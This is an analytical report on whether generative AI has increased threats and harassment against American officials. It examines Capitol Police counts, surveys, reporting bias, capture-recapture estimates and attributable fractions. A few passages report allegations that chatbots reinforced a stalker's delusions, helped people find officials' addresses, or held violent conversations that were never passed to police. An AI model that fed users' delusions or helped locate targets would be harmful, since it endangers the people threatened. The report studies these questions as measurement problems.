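Donald Trump is the target of 47 percent of the violent posts. Rhetoric against the Republicans on the list rose 364 percent, compared with 124 percent for the Democrats, and the gap opened after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024. Because so many of the posts target one man, the total depends heavily on his career, and his return to the presidency would have raised it with or without AI.

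### Threats to local officials

THD, Princeton's dataset on local officials, recorded 550 events in 2025, according to the Bridging Divides Initiative. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) reports that the 2024 total was 14 percent higher than in 2023 and 74 percent higher than in 2022, which implies a rise of about 53 percent from 2022 to 2023.

Most of the growth therefore came in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Some of it may reflect more complete counting rather than more incidents, because Princeton's researchers introduced the dataset in 2022, and new datasets often miss incidents that a practiced team would find. Growth then slowed while chatbots became better and far more popular. The Bridging Divides Initiative reported that THD recorded more than 250 events in the first half of 2025, 9 percent more than in the same months of 2024.

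The Bridging Divides Initiative's first tally for March 2026 was 15, close to its first tally of 14 for December 2025. On these figures, there had been no surge by the spring of the midterm year.

### What officials report in surveys

A survey can reach officials who never called the police and whose cases never made the news. The Bridging Divides Initiative and the research organization CivicPulse have surveyed local elected officials about insults, harassment, threats and physical attacks since August 2022. The Initiative's *Benchmarking Report* covers the first four rounds, with 1,400 officials. By early 2026 there had been 13 rounds and more than 6,500 responses, and the Initiative described the results as a "persistent high baseline since 2022".

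Hostility stayed elevated through the last quarter of 2024, after the presidential election, and was about the same in the third quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before. However, the Bridging Divides Initiative found that more officials said in the third quarter that hostility had made them less willing to take part in political and civic life. The survey came soon after the Minnesota assassinations, so officials may have been reacting to attacks on others. If AI makes threats more frightening without making them more common, answers to this kind of question would reflect that, but they would also reflect any other source of fear.

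KSL NewsRadio reported on a survey of school board members in which more than one in three said they had been insulted in the previous quarter, more than one in six harassed and more than one in 12 threatened. A figure that combines the three therefore mostly reflects insults.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, found that 32 percent of local election officials had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, down from 38 percent in its 2025 survey. The surveys had fewer than about 500 respondents a year, so the six-point drop could plausibly be sampling error. The 2025 survey also followed a presidential election, when these officials are most exposed. Northeastern Global News points out that the surveys have found widespread hostility but no clear upward trend since they began in 2021.

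The Brennan Center also asked how threats arrived. Of the 14 percent of officials who had received threats, 65 percent had received one in person, most often at the office. A chatbot can influence someone who goes on to make a threat in person, but it doesn't help them deliver it. If people use AI as a tool for making threats, the effect should appear mainly in emails, voicemails, images and posts, so a survey is much more useful if it records the medium of each threat.

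The 2025 increases were larger for more prominent targets. Cases involving Congress rose 58 percent and threats to the Supreme Court 28 percent, while threats to federal judges rose 10 percent and THD's count for local officials rose 9 percent in the first half of the year. If AI had simply made threats easier to produce, we would expect local officials to receive many more as well. The small local increase is only weak evidence against such an effect, because people threaten whomever they are angry at, and in 2025 that was often a national politician.

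### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

To judge whether a count is unusually high, researchers need data from before the suspected cause. T2V's data begin in January 2023, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which is after ChatGPT's release. The CivicPulse survey covers about four months before the release, and ISD's study covers 14 months. The Capitol Police counts cover nearly six years before it and three full years after, so they are the best of these series for trying different baselines.

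One reasonable approach is to assume that the earlier growth would have continued. A straight line fitted to the counts for 2017 to 2022 rises by 935 cases a year and reaches 9,311 in 2022. Extending it gives:

expected cases = 9,311 + 935 × (years after 2022)

For 2025, this predicts about 12,116 cases. The police recorded 14,938, an excess of about 2,822.

We could also reasonably assume that threats had leveled off by 2020. Using the 2020 to 2022 average of about 8,580 as the baseline, the 2025 excess is 6,358, more than twice the previous estimate. Two other simple baselines widen the range of estimates further.

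| Baseline | Expected in 2024 | Excess in 2024 | Expected in 2025 | Excess in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year's count | 8,008 | +1,466 | 9,474 | +5,464 |
| Average of 2020 to 2022 | 8,580 | +894 | 8,580 | +6,358 |
| Straight line, 2017 to 2022 | 11,181 | −1,707 | 12,116 | +2,822 |
| Constant percentage growth, 2017 to 2022 | 13,163 | −3,689 | 15,306 | −368 |

For 2024, the choice of baseline determines whether an analyst would report more cases than expected or fewer. The same police figures are about 900 cases above the average and about 1,700 below the straight line.

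The 2025 count was higher than three of the four predictions. The fourth assumes that cases would have kept growing by about 16 percent a year, which puts it slightly above even 2025's record count. Small choices about the data also matter. Leaving 2022 out of the straight-line prediction, on the grounds that it was an unusual year, raises the prediction for 2025 to 15,735, about 800 more than the actual count.

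These predictions are also very uncertain because they rest on so few years. The counts for 2017 to 2022 typically differ from the fitted line by about 1,300 cases. A 95 percent range for 2025 that allows for this scatter and for uncertainty about the line's slope runs from roughly 5,900 to 18,400, and the actual count is well inside it. With the 2020 to 2022 average, which is based on only three counts, the range is roughly 3,300 to 13,900, and the actual count is just above it. So whether 2025 was statistically unusual also depends on the baseline.

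Both main assumptions could be wrong. Steady growth had already ended in 2022, which is evidence against assuming a straight line. But the plateau is an average over years that included a pandemic, a disputed presidential election and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Those years may have been unusually bad, so threats might have fallen below that average without AI.

Whichever baseline is used, the excess above it includes the effects of new political conflicts and of any change in how the police open cases. AI's effect could be larger than the excess if other causes were reducing threats.

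The timing is some evidence against a large effect that began with ChatGPT's release. Millions of people were using chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but there were no more cases in either year than in 2021. If chatbots caused the jump in 2025, either their effect was delayed or something about AI changed that year. Both are possible, since image, video and voice tools improved quickly and use kept growing.

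### Election years

The election-year surges in threats and harassment against local officials have mostly affected election officials and poll workers, according to the Princeton team in Just Security. THD's count spiked in November 2024 and fell back in December. Terrorists have also targeted each of the past several American elections, according to *The Terrorism Threat to the 2026 Midterm Elections* (McCabe 2026).

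The U.S. Capitol Police also say that concerning statements and threats usually increase in election years, but their annual counts give this little support. Cases rose every year from 2018 to 2025 except 2022, which was an election year. From 2018 to 2024, cases rose by an average of 567 in election years and 1,089 in the years between.

The most likely reason is that a calendar year is a poor unit for this purpose. Hostility may build in the autumn and continue after the vote, so its worst consequences can fall in the following year, as they did in January 2021. Monthly counts would show this pattern much better. Members of Congress are also in the news all the time, while most people notice a county election clerk only during an election, so the cycle should be stronger for local election staff than for Congress.

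A fair test compares the same stage of the election cycle. For the 2026 midterms, that means comparing September through November 2026 with the same months of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Even this comparison covers only two elections, and much besides AI changed between them.

### Spikes after shocks

A single event can sharply increase the number of threats. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025, THD's initial monthly count rose from nearly 20 events in August to almost 60 in September. The Bridging Divides Initiative attributes the increase mainly to threats against officials after the shooting. People began doxing and harassing teachers, professors and journalists over real or supposed criticism of Kirk, and the Bridging Divides Initiative's *Data Snapshot* (2025) identifies local officeholders as another main target of the campaign.

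The spike faded quickly. The Bridging Divides Initiative's initial count for October was 25 events, and the main motives were again local disputes and personal legal troubles. Its October update also added more than 50 events from earlier months, so September's true total may have been well above 60.

THD's count had also risen in July 2024, when a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. King, a reporter for the Michigan Advance, wrote that it went from just over 30 events in June to at least 70 in July, and that more than a third of the July events were death threats. In both cases the first published count rose by about 40 events. AI use had grown a lot between the two attacks, so if AI made it much easier to join in a wave of threats, the later wave might have been bigger. But two cases are too few to settle this, and an attempt on a presidential candidate's life is a different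 provocation from the murder of an activist.

Online hostility is even more volatile. ISD found that violent posts about California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rose 950 percent above his monthly median during the January 2025 wildfires and 1,600 percent above it that June, when protests in Los Angeles turned into a confrontation with the federal government. Politicians sometimes prolong these spikes by answering threats with angry statements, which prompt counterthreats from their supporters.

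Such clustering makes counts overdispersed, meaning they vary more than they would if incidents happened independently. Counts of independent incidents have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) about equal to their mean. THD's initial counts for six months of 2025 were roughly 40 in June, 30 in July, 20 in August, 60 in September, 25 in October and 14 in December. Their mean is 31.5 and their variance is about 274, nearly nine times as large.

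Suppose a new AI video tool came out and THD then recorded 45 events in a month. If incidents were independent, the standard deviation would be 5.6, and 45 would be more than two standard deviations above the mean. The actual standard deviation is about 16.5, so 45 is less than one standard deviation above the mean and wouldn't be surprising. Researchers who ignore overdispersion will repeatedly mistake the aftermath of a shooting or speech for an effect of AI.

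One sender can also produce a cluster of incidents. In October 2026, envelopes containing white powder reached congressional offices around the country. Heller (2026), in *Security official warns of more suspicious letters to lawmakers*, reports that at least a few dozen House Democrats said they had received suspicious mail, as did several senators from both parties. The envelopes looked so alike that staff in some offices recognized them before opening them. As of October 19, none of the letters to Congress had been found to contain anything hazardous.

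If the Capitol Police count each envelope as a case, one mailing campaign will add dozens of cases to their 2026 total, just before an election. T2V excludes hoaxes, so it would probably record none of them. An analyst studying whether AI raised threats that autumn should run the comparison twice, once counting every letter and once counting the mailing as one incident, and should be wary of any result that appears only when every letter is counted.

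## How much of a recorded rise is a change in reporting?

No dataset contains every incident. The share of real incidents that end up in a dataset is its reporting rate, so:

recorded incidents = true incidents × reporting rate

Suppose officials in one state receive 1,000 threats every year. If a dataset captures 10 percent of them one year and 15 percent the next, it will show 100 threats and then 150, a 50 percent rise even though the actual number of threats stayed the same.

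A low reporting rate doesn't distort a trend if the rate stays the same. If the rate changes, the same change distorts the trend more when the rate starts low. A rise of five percentage points increases the count by half if the rate was 10 percent, but by only about 6 percent if it was 80 percent. Hardly anyone measures the reporting rate, but an analyst who knew it for both the start and end of the period could correct the trend by dividing the growth factor for recorded incidents by the growth factor for the reporting rate. If recorded incidents grew by 50 percent and the reporting rate by 20 percent, true incidents grew by 25 percent (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

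### Where incidents drop out

Before a threat is recorded in a dataset, the official usually has to tell someone, the police have to open a case or a journalist has to write a story, and a coder has to find that case or story. For datasets of criminal charges, a prosecutor also has to file charges. The overall reporting rate is the product of the shares that get through each stage, so small changes compound. If the share getting through each of four stages rises by 10 percent, the final count rises by 46 percent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), even if the number of threats stays the same.

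The best evidence on the first stage comes from surveys of local election officials. In early 2022, only 46 percent of threats reached law enforcement, according to Route Fifty's *1-in-6 Election Officials Report Being Threatened* (2022). In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024), 54 percent of threatened officials said they had told law enforcement, and in its *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) the figure was a little over 60 percent. Even if the number of threats had stayed the same, police would have heard about roughly a third more of them in 2025 than in 2022.

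That estimate is rough because few respondents had received threats (105 in 2024). With samples of about 100, the eight-point rise between 2022 and 2024 is barely larger than its standard error, and the full rise from 2022 to 2025 is about twice its standard error. The 2024 survey also asked whether officials had ever received a threat, so its answers mix recent threats with old ones. Reporting of new threats may therefore have changed faster than these figures indicate.

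Officials had good reasons to report more, since they are more likely to report a nasty voicemail when they know whom to call. VOA reported that in 2022 more than 40 percent of officials had never heard of the task force the Justice Department set up in 2021 to prosecute threats against election workers. By 2024, according to the Brennan Center, 52 percent had exchanged contact details with law enforcement since the 2020 election, and 24 percent had set up a system for sharing information.

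Reporting can also fall when officials lose trust in the agency they report to. In June 2025 hackers broke into an Arizona state website and replaced candidates' photos with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, delayed telling the federal cybersecurity agency because his office had lost confidence in it, according to the *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026). This was a hack, not a threat, but an official deciding whether to report a threat also has to judge whether to trust the agency.

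Recorded counts also depend on whom officials tell. In the 2024 survey, 54 percent of threatened officials reported a threat. Of those, 72 percent went to local law enforcement and 12 percent to a federal agency, so about 6 percent of all threatened officials told a federal agency. A federal count would miss the others, except any whose reports local police passed on.

The police then discard most of what they receive. The Justice Department's *Readout of Election Threats Task Force Briefing with Election Officials and Workers* gives figures for the task force's first year:

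| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Contacts that election workers reported as hostile or harassing | More than 1,000 |
| Contacts that met the threshold for a federal criminal investigation | About 11 percent |
| Separate investigations | Under 5 percent of the number of contacts |
| Federal cases that the task force charged or joined | 5 |

Most of the rejected contacts were abusive but contained no threat of unlawful violence. Shannon Hiller, who runs Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, calls such conduct "lawful but awful" in CBS News' *Harassment of local officials on the rise*, and says only a small percentage of it has a legal solution. The task force was right to drop these contacts as criminal matters, but they still count as harassment, so a study of harassment can't rely on police cases.

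Charges can also rise at a different rate from reports. By May 2024 the Justice Department had received over 2,000 reports of threats or harassment from election workers, according to the Royal Examiner. That September, Romero and Charalambous (2024), in *DOJ task force, formed in 2021 to fight election threats*, put the number of cases at 20. Reports had roughly doubled since the first-year briefing, while cases had quadrupled. Prosecutions take time, so many of the later cases probably came from earlier threats.

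Changes in press coverage can also affect the count. The Impact Project, a group that maps changes in American public services, searched ten years of news stories to map threats to public servants. Its director, Abby Andre, says in Federal News Network's *The Impact Project expands reach with new map* that threats increased over that period, especially at the local level, and that data from Princeton and the University of Nebraska at Omaha show the same. This agreement gives her finding some support, but the map and Princeton's dataset both depend heavily on the news. If editors became more interested in threats to librarians and school boards after the pandemic, both counts would rise even if threats did not.

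Princeton's own surveys suggest that little of the hostility gets through all these stages. In 2022 and 2023, nearly one in six local officials reported threats in any three-month period, according to the Bridging Divides Initiative. At that rate, about 550 of every 3,300 officials would receive a threat in a single quarter, which matches the number of events THD recorded nationwide in all of 2025. The United States has far more than 3,300 local elected officials. The surveys may well overstate the rate, since people who have faced hostility are more likely to answer. Even if they overstate it tenfold, THD still captures only a small fraction of incidents.

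That makes THD's trend sensitive to modest improvements in reporting. THD's count rose by 74 percent from 2022 to 2024, while Hiller (2026) reports that hostility in the surveys stayed high but steady. If the true number of incidents was flat, the share that THD recorded must have risen by the same proportion, for example from 1 percent to 1.74 percent, which is plausible for a new dataset. But the surveys ask whether an official experienced each kind of hostility, not how often, so the same officials may have received more threats without the surveys showing it.

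### When agencies change what they take in

The U.S. Capitol Police changed how they collect reports before and during the 2025 jump in cases. In 2024 they opened a center that takes reports around the clock about the safety of members of Congress, and they have since expanded it. They acknowledge that their outreach to congressional offices has increased reporting. Their formal agreements with other police departments rose from about 115 to more than 350 in 2025. These agreements mainly concern protection in members' home districts, but a department with a contact in Washington is probably more likely to pass on reports of threats.

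The annual totals don't show how much of the 58 percent rise in cases came from these changes. Because a reporting rate can't exceed 100 percent, better reporting could explain the whole rise only if the police recorded less than about 63 percent of incidents in 2024 (9,474 / 14,938 ≈ 0.63). That is plausible, given how many threats election officials don't report. If the reporting rate rose by 20 percent, true incidents rose by 31 percent, and if it rose by 40 percent, they rose by 13 percent. These calculations assume that the police kept the same standard for a concerning statement. If they began opening cases for milder remarks, the 63 percent limit doesn't apply.

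For election workers, federal reporting has probably become less complete. In March 2025, senators asked the Justice Department about the status and future of its Election Threats Task Force (Route Fifty, *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks*, 2025). The list of cases on the task force's archived page runs only to October 2024. The page may be out of date, but the department has also cut back related work. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that department leaders eliminated a central election command post, ended mandatory election-law training for prosecutors and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings. Pagliery's *The Justice Department Hasn't Taken Its Usual Steps* (2026) also reports that the department appeared to be scrapping the center that monitors emergencies on Election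 Day.

Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections program and was arguing against the cuts, told House Democrats in April 2026 that the federal apparatus for election security had been "substantially dismantled". If the task force has gone dormant, federal cases involving election workers could fall in 2026 even if threats rise, but congressional cases could rise because of the Capitol Police's larger intake. An analyst who took both counts at face value might conclude that people had switched from threatening election workers to threatening Congress.

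### The dispute over mobile phones and violence

A new technology can change both how much violence occurs and how much of it gets reported. Political scientists have argued over this problem since mobile phones spread through Africa.

In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometers across. They compared mobile coverage in 2007 with the location of organized, deadly violence in 2008. Squares with coverage were significantly more likely to have violence, even after they allowed for differences such as population and wealth. They argued that phones help members of armed groups coordinate. But their violence data came largely from news reports, and journalists also use phones, so violence may have been more likely to be reported in squares with coverage.

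Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite in Iraq, where insurgent violence fell when mobile coverage improved. They combined data on the growth of the mobile network from 2004 to 2009 with the American military's records of insurgent attacks, and compared the same districts as coverage expanded and the areas around individual towers before and after the towers began operating. Possible explanations are that civilians with phones could safely inform on insurgents and that soldiers could listen to insurgents' calls.

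Both studies could be right about the places they covered, since few African governments had the American army's surveillance equipment. But their data also differed in an important way, because soldiers log an attack on their patrol whether or not a reporter can get a phone signal.

Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested whether mobile phone coverage affects the reporting of violence. He checked which incidents in military records from Afghanistan also appeared in a dataset based on news reports, and found that incidents in places with mobile coverage were more likely to appear. In the African data, he then looked separately at deadlier events, which reporters tend to hear about even without a phone network. The link between mobile coverage and violence was weaker for those events, which suggests that better reporting produced at least part of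 the original result. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in 2017 that reporting bias was unlikely to explain all of it.

Differences in reporting can even reverse a finding. Suppose an area without mobile phone coverage has 100 attacks and the press reports 40 of them. A similar area with phone coverage has only 80 attacks, because phones help the police, but the press reports 60 percent of them, or 48. The news-based count is then 20 percent higher in the area with phone coverage, although the true number of attacks is 20 percent lower.

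Researchers studying AI and threats face the same difficulty, but they have no records as useful as the military's. Nobody logs every threat to every mayor, so the nearest equivalents are surveys and the logs some offices keep of their own mail and calls.

### Reporting biases that come with AI

Some of AI's effects on reporting distort the total number of incidents, while others distort the share that seems to involve AI.

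People who send many messages can distort the recorded total the most. Repeat senders were common before chatbots. The Justice Department reported that in half of the task force's first-year investigations with a known source, the source had contacted the victim more than once. If someone uses a chatbot to write each message in a different style and sends each from a new account, the police may open several cases for one person. The extra messages are real and may frighten their target more, but they don't mean that more people are making threats.

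Automated monitoring also raises the number of recorded threats. If a mayor's staff used to read a tenth of the posts that mentioned her and new software reads them all, it could find ten times as many threats in its first month. ISD's study of violent posts avoided this problem by searching several years of posts with the same method. Software can also lower the count, because a threat that a spam filter deletes may never reach anyone who would report it.

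AI's apparent share of incidents depends on the evidence that people leave behind. Someone who asks a chatbot for a councilor's address may leave a dated transcript, perhaps stating the reason, while someone who looked it up in a phone book in 1995 left no trace. Comparing documented uses of the two would make AI seem far more important than phone books were. Internet search histories are a fairer comparison, because investigators can recover those too.

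Police and journalists have also started to look for AI. If 100 threats a year involve a chatbot, and investigators find evidence of it in 20 of them one year and 50 the next, recorded AI cases rise by 150 percent even though people used chatbots no more than before. Officials may also be more inclined to suspect AI. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 63 percent of local election officials worried that AI would make their job harder or more dangerous.

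Undetected text biases the share in the other direction. A fake video often has visible flaws, but a three-line threatening email from a chatbot looks like one a person typed. Unless the police obtain the sender's account or device, nobody will record it as AI-made. Datasets will therefore tend to overrepresent images and video among AI-related threats and miss many text threats, which are the easiest to make and perhaps the most common.

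### Ways to correct the count

Surveys are the most useful check on event data, but few people answer them. Ramachandran and colleagues invited 7,558 state legislators and received 354 responses (4.68 percent). They acknowledge that legislators who had experienced hostility may have been more likely to take part. The surveys of local officeholders had response rates between 5 and 7 percent.

If threatened officials are more likely than others to answer a survey, and the difference stays constant, the survey overstates the level of threats but distorts the trend less. Suppose 10 percent of officials receive threats each year, and threatened officials are twice as likely as others to respond. The survey will report about 18 percent. If they are only one and a half times as likely to respond the next year, perhaps because the invitation no longer mentions threats, the survey will report about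 14 percent. That is a fall of about four points, although the share of officials receiving threats has not changed.

Weighting can also change a trend. According to Route Fifty, the Brennan Center's 2024 survey originally found that 38 percent of local election officials had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. The Brennan Center later corrected an error in its weights, which lowered the figure to 36 percent. Its 2025 figure was 38 percent, so the correction turned a flat trend into a small rise. Results from the survey of local officeholders could also change if people started to use the word "threat" more loosely, because that survey, unlike the legislators' survey, didn't define the word for its respondents.

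Another check is to compare severe incidents with minor ones, as Weidmann did with deaths. Almost every shooting at an official's home reaches the police and the press, while few abusive emails do. If recorded abusive emails double and recorded shootings stay flat, better reporting of emails is one possible reason, but the same pattern would appear if AI made threats easier to write and had no effect on shootings. The comparison is more informative within one medium. If recorded explicit death threats by email stay flat while milder abusive emails double, a change in reporting is a more likely explanation, because AI can help write both.

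Researchers can also keep their sources fixed. If they count only incidents from newspapers and partners that were available throughout the period, a new source can't create a rise. This makes the dataset smaller, and it shrinks further as local newspapers close. The remaining papers may also change what they cover, so it helps to track how many stories they publish about threats in general.

Counting senders as well as messages would reveal much of the distortion from bulk sending. If messages rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while known senders rise only from 500 to 520, most of the increase comes from more messages per sender. The number of targets is useful too, because 3,000 messages to one judge are a different problem from the same number spread evenly across 3,000 judges. Many senders are anonymous, so the sender count will always be incomplete, and the analyst should report how many messages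 could not be traced.

### Estimating missing incidents from overlapping lists

Researchers can use two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many both lists missed. Biologists count fish the same way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the police in a state have a list of 400 threats for one year, and an association of mayors has a list of 300. Sixty threats appear on both. The police therefore know about 60 of the association's 300 threats, or 20 percent. If the association's list is a fair sample of all threats, the police must also know about 20 percent of all threats, which means that their 400 are a fifth of the total:

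estimated total = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

The two lists contain 640 different threats (400 + 300 − 60), which leaves an estimated 1,360 on neither. The reporting rate is 20 percent for the police and 15 percent for the association. Because only 60 threats appear on both lists, chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 1,600 to 2,400. Repeating the estimate each year would show whether a rise on either list came from more threats or from better reporting.

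The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a threat's chance of being on the other. This is often false. If the association tells mayors to call the police whenever they report a threat, the overlap might grow from 60 threats to 120, and the estimate would fall to 1,000 even if the true total was still 2,000. If mayors instead tend to contact either the police or the association but not both, the overlap might be only 30, and the estimate would double to 4,000.

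Two lists can be dependent even when their compilers share no information, because serious threats are more likely to appear on both. Imagine that 200 of the 2,000 threats are serious. The police record 160 of those and the association 120, with 96 in common. Of the other 1,800, the police record 240 and the association 180, with 24 in common. The lists still contain 400 and 300 threats, but the overlap is now 120 and the estimate is 1,000, half the true number.

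In this case there is a simple remedy, which is to make a separate estimate for each group:

serious threats = (160 × 120) / 96 = 200

other threats = (240 × 180) / 24 = 1,800

The sum is 2,000, which is the correct total. Researchers could likewise separate threats by whether they were emailed or made in person, or by how prominent the official is. With a third list, they can also estimate how strongly the lists depend on one another, but they must still make an assumption about the threats that appear on none of them.

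Matching is another source of error. If an analyst overlooks 15 of the 60 true matches, the estimate rises from 2,000 to about 2,670. Bulk messages make such mistakes more likely, because it is hard to tell whether two similar emails on different lists are the same one. Privacy protections also make them more likely. The Impact Project removes the names of both targets and perpetrators and gives each incident's location only by zip code or county, according to Federal News Network. That protects people who have already received threats, but it leaves analysts with little information for matching incidents across lists.

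Two lists based on news coverage are a poor choice, because both will probably include the same widely reported threats and both will miss any that the news didn't cover. A city's police records and a log kept by the mayor's staff would be better, as long as the staff write down every threat before deciding whether to call the police.

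## How can AI's effect be separated from other causes?

If researchers knew exactly how many threats officials received each year, they would still have to work out how many of them AI had caused. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask how much lung cancer comes from smoking. They express the answer as an attributable fraction, the share of observed cases that would not have occurred without the suspected cause:

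attributable fraction = (observed rate − counterfactual rate) / observed rate

*Nutritional Risk Profiles and Poor Self-Perceived Oral Health in Hungarian Adults* uses this formula to estimate how much poor oral health would disappear if everyone had a healthy diet. If a country's officials received 50 threats per 1,000 officials in a year and would have received 45 without AI, the attributable fraction would be (50 − 45) / 50, or 10 percent. AI would also have increased threats by 11 percent, because that figure is measured against the 45 threats expected without AI. The gap between the two percentages widens as the effect grows. If AI doubled the number of threats, the increase would be 100 percent and the attributable fraction 50 percent. If AI prevented more threats than it added, the fraction would be negative.

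The same calculation for the Capitol Police cases of 2025 gives an excess of 19 percent of all cases against the straight-line baseline and 43 percent against the 2020 to 2022 average. Both figures include the effects of every other cause of the rise, along with any effect of AI.

An attributable fraction also depends on how we imagine removing the cause. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) makes this point about estimates of deaths caused by obesity, and argues that better data or statistics can't resolve the ambiguity. "Without AI" could mean that nobody had released a chatbot, that every chatbot refused to write threats, or that technology companies had built no data centers. Each scenario would remove different incidents, so researchers have to say which one they are comparing with the actual world.

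### Judging a single case

To judge AI's effect on a single threat or attack, investigators ask whether it would have happened as soon and as severely without AI. *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* describes this kind of comparison as one between two almost identical universes that differ only in the exposure (here, AI) and its consequences. Investigators can observe only one universe, so they have to infer what would have happened in the other from the suspect's past behavior and the available alternatives to AI.

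Someone who mailed handwritten threats for years before trying a chatbot would probably have kept sending them without it. The case for AI's influence is stronger if a person with no history of hostility formed a plan over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, although the person may have brought the idea to the chatbot. If the chatbot only supplied an address that a search engine would also have found, it probably made little difference.

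AI can bring forward an attack that would have happened later, so its measured effect depends on the period counted. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* deals with this by counting only the cases that occur before a given age. Suppose a man attacks a mayor in November after a chatbot helps him find the mayor's home, and without the chatbot he would have done so the following February. AI then adds one attack to the first year's total but none to the two-year total. The three months could still matter, since a relative might have noticed the plan in that time and called the police.

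A change in severity can move an act from one count to another. If a chatbot turns an insulting email into an explicit death threat, the count of threats rises by one, the count of harassment cases falls by one, and the combined total stays the same.

Databases of AI incidents can easily attribute harm to AI without addressing whether it would have happened anyway. OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026) summarizes a lawsuit by a California woman who alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions and enabled months of stalking. The OECD's monitor classifies this as an event in which the use of AI "directly led" to harm. If her account is right, AI was heavily involved, but the man might have stalked her without it.

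Collecting more cases doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 survey responses describing mental health harm linked to chatbots, 95 from users and 90 from people close to them. Four describe a suicide. The paper treats the responses as an early warning and makes no claim about how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. People who talked to a chatbot during a similar crisis and recovered had no reason to fill in the survey.

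What analysts can do is give each case a probability that it depended on AI, and then add the probabilities up. Suppose a state records 500 threats, 20 of which involved AI. Reviewers judge that 12 of those had a 5 percent chance of depending on it, six had a 30 percent chance and two had an 80 percent chance:

(12 × 0.05) + (6 × 0.30) + (2 × 0.80) = 4 threats

The estimated fraction attributable to AI is 4 / 500, or 0.8 percent. The probabilities are judgments, so at least two people should assign them independently, as with any other coding.

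### A ceiling from case files

AI can't account for more incidents than it played a causal part in. In this example, AI was involved in 20 of 500 threats, so its attributable fraction can't exceed 4 percent even if every one of the 20 depended on it:

attributable fraction = share of incidents involving AI × share of those that would not have happened without it

This ceiling is useful because calculating it doesn't require guessing what a suspect would have done without AI. But it holds only if investigators looked for AI use. If they searched suspects' devices in 100 of the 500 cases and found AI use in eight, the ceiling is about 8 percent (8 / 100). Dividing by all 500 would give a misleading 1.6 percent. With only 100 searches, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 15 percent. Police also search devices more often in serious cases, so the searched cases may not resemble the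 rest.

The ceiling does not hold when AI's influence leaves no trace in a case file. A man might watch hundreds of AI-generated videos of immigrants attacking people, believe they are real, and then write a threat to his mayor without using AI. Detectives would find no chatbot logs, and he couldn't tell them about the AI videos because he wouldn't know AI had made them.

Reviewing case files for AI use also undercounts AI's effect when one incident sets off others. THD's first monthly count rose by about 40 events after the murder of Charlie Kirk. If an attack that depended on a chatbot provoked a wave of the same size, AI would have led to 41 incidents but would appear in the case files for only one. A low ceiling from case files is therefore good evidence that AI matters little as a tool, but much weaker evidence about its influence on public anger. To measure that influence, researchers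 have to look at the total number of incidents.

### What a study of totals has to settle

Few researchers had tried to measure generative AI's effects on society by the start of 2025. For a Carnegie Endowment workshop, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment (*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off lab experiments on narrow topics, such as whether people could tell AI-made content from human work. The workshop's 16 participants, who included investigators of AI abuse, settled on four questions that any serious study must answer.

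| Question | For threats against officials |
|---|---|
| Which methods can reliably detect AI-generated content? | Flaws may reveal a fake video, but a short email usually needs evidence from the sender's device or account |
| What is the baseline? | Most American series begin shortly before or after ChatGPT's release |
| Is the system complex or more controlled? | National politics is very complex, while the incoming mail of one city hall is fairly controlled |
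| What other factors influence it, and how can the study account for them? | Elections, shootings, policy disputes and changes in reporting |

Lai and colleagues are more hopeful about isolating AI's effect in controlled systems, such as a hospital that records every use of AI and tracks its patients' health. A city hall that logged every hostile message could be studied in a similar way, though researchers would learn little from it about threats elsewhere.

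AI's effect is harder to isolate than most because people adopted AI so fast. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, cite OpenAI's figure of about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by November 2023, a year after its release. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers already used language models at work. Researchers will therefore struggle to find an American town without AI to use as a comparison.

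People also use chatbots in private. PERF (2026), an American police research organization, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police to an 18-year-old's conversations about gun violence but decided against it. The teenager later killed eight people in a mass shooting at a school. Researchers who count incidents are even less likely than police to learn of such conversations.

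A randomized trial avoids many of these problems, because chance decides who gets which treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation, by text or voice, for four weeks. That was enough to study loneliness and emotional dependence, but far too little to study threats. If one person in 10,000 threatens an official each year, researchers would have to run about 130 trials of this size and length to expect a single threat. They therefore have to rely on comparisons they didn't design.

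### Before and after a release

The simplest approach compares the periods before and after an AI product appeared. In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a trend to the earlier data, extend it, and check whether later counts depart from it. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the product.

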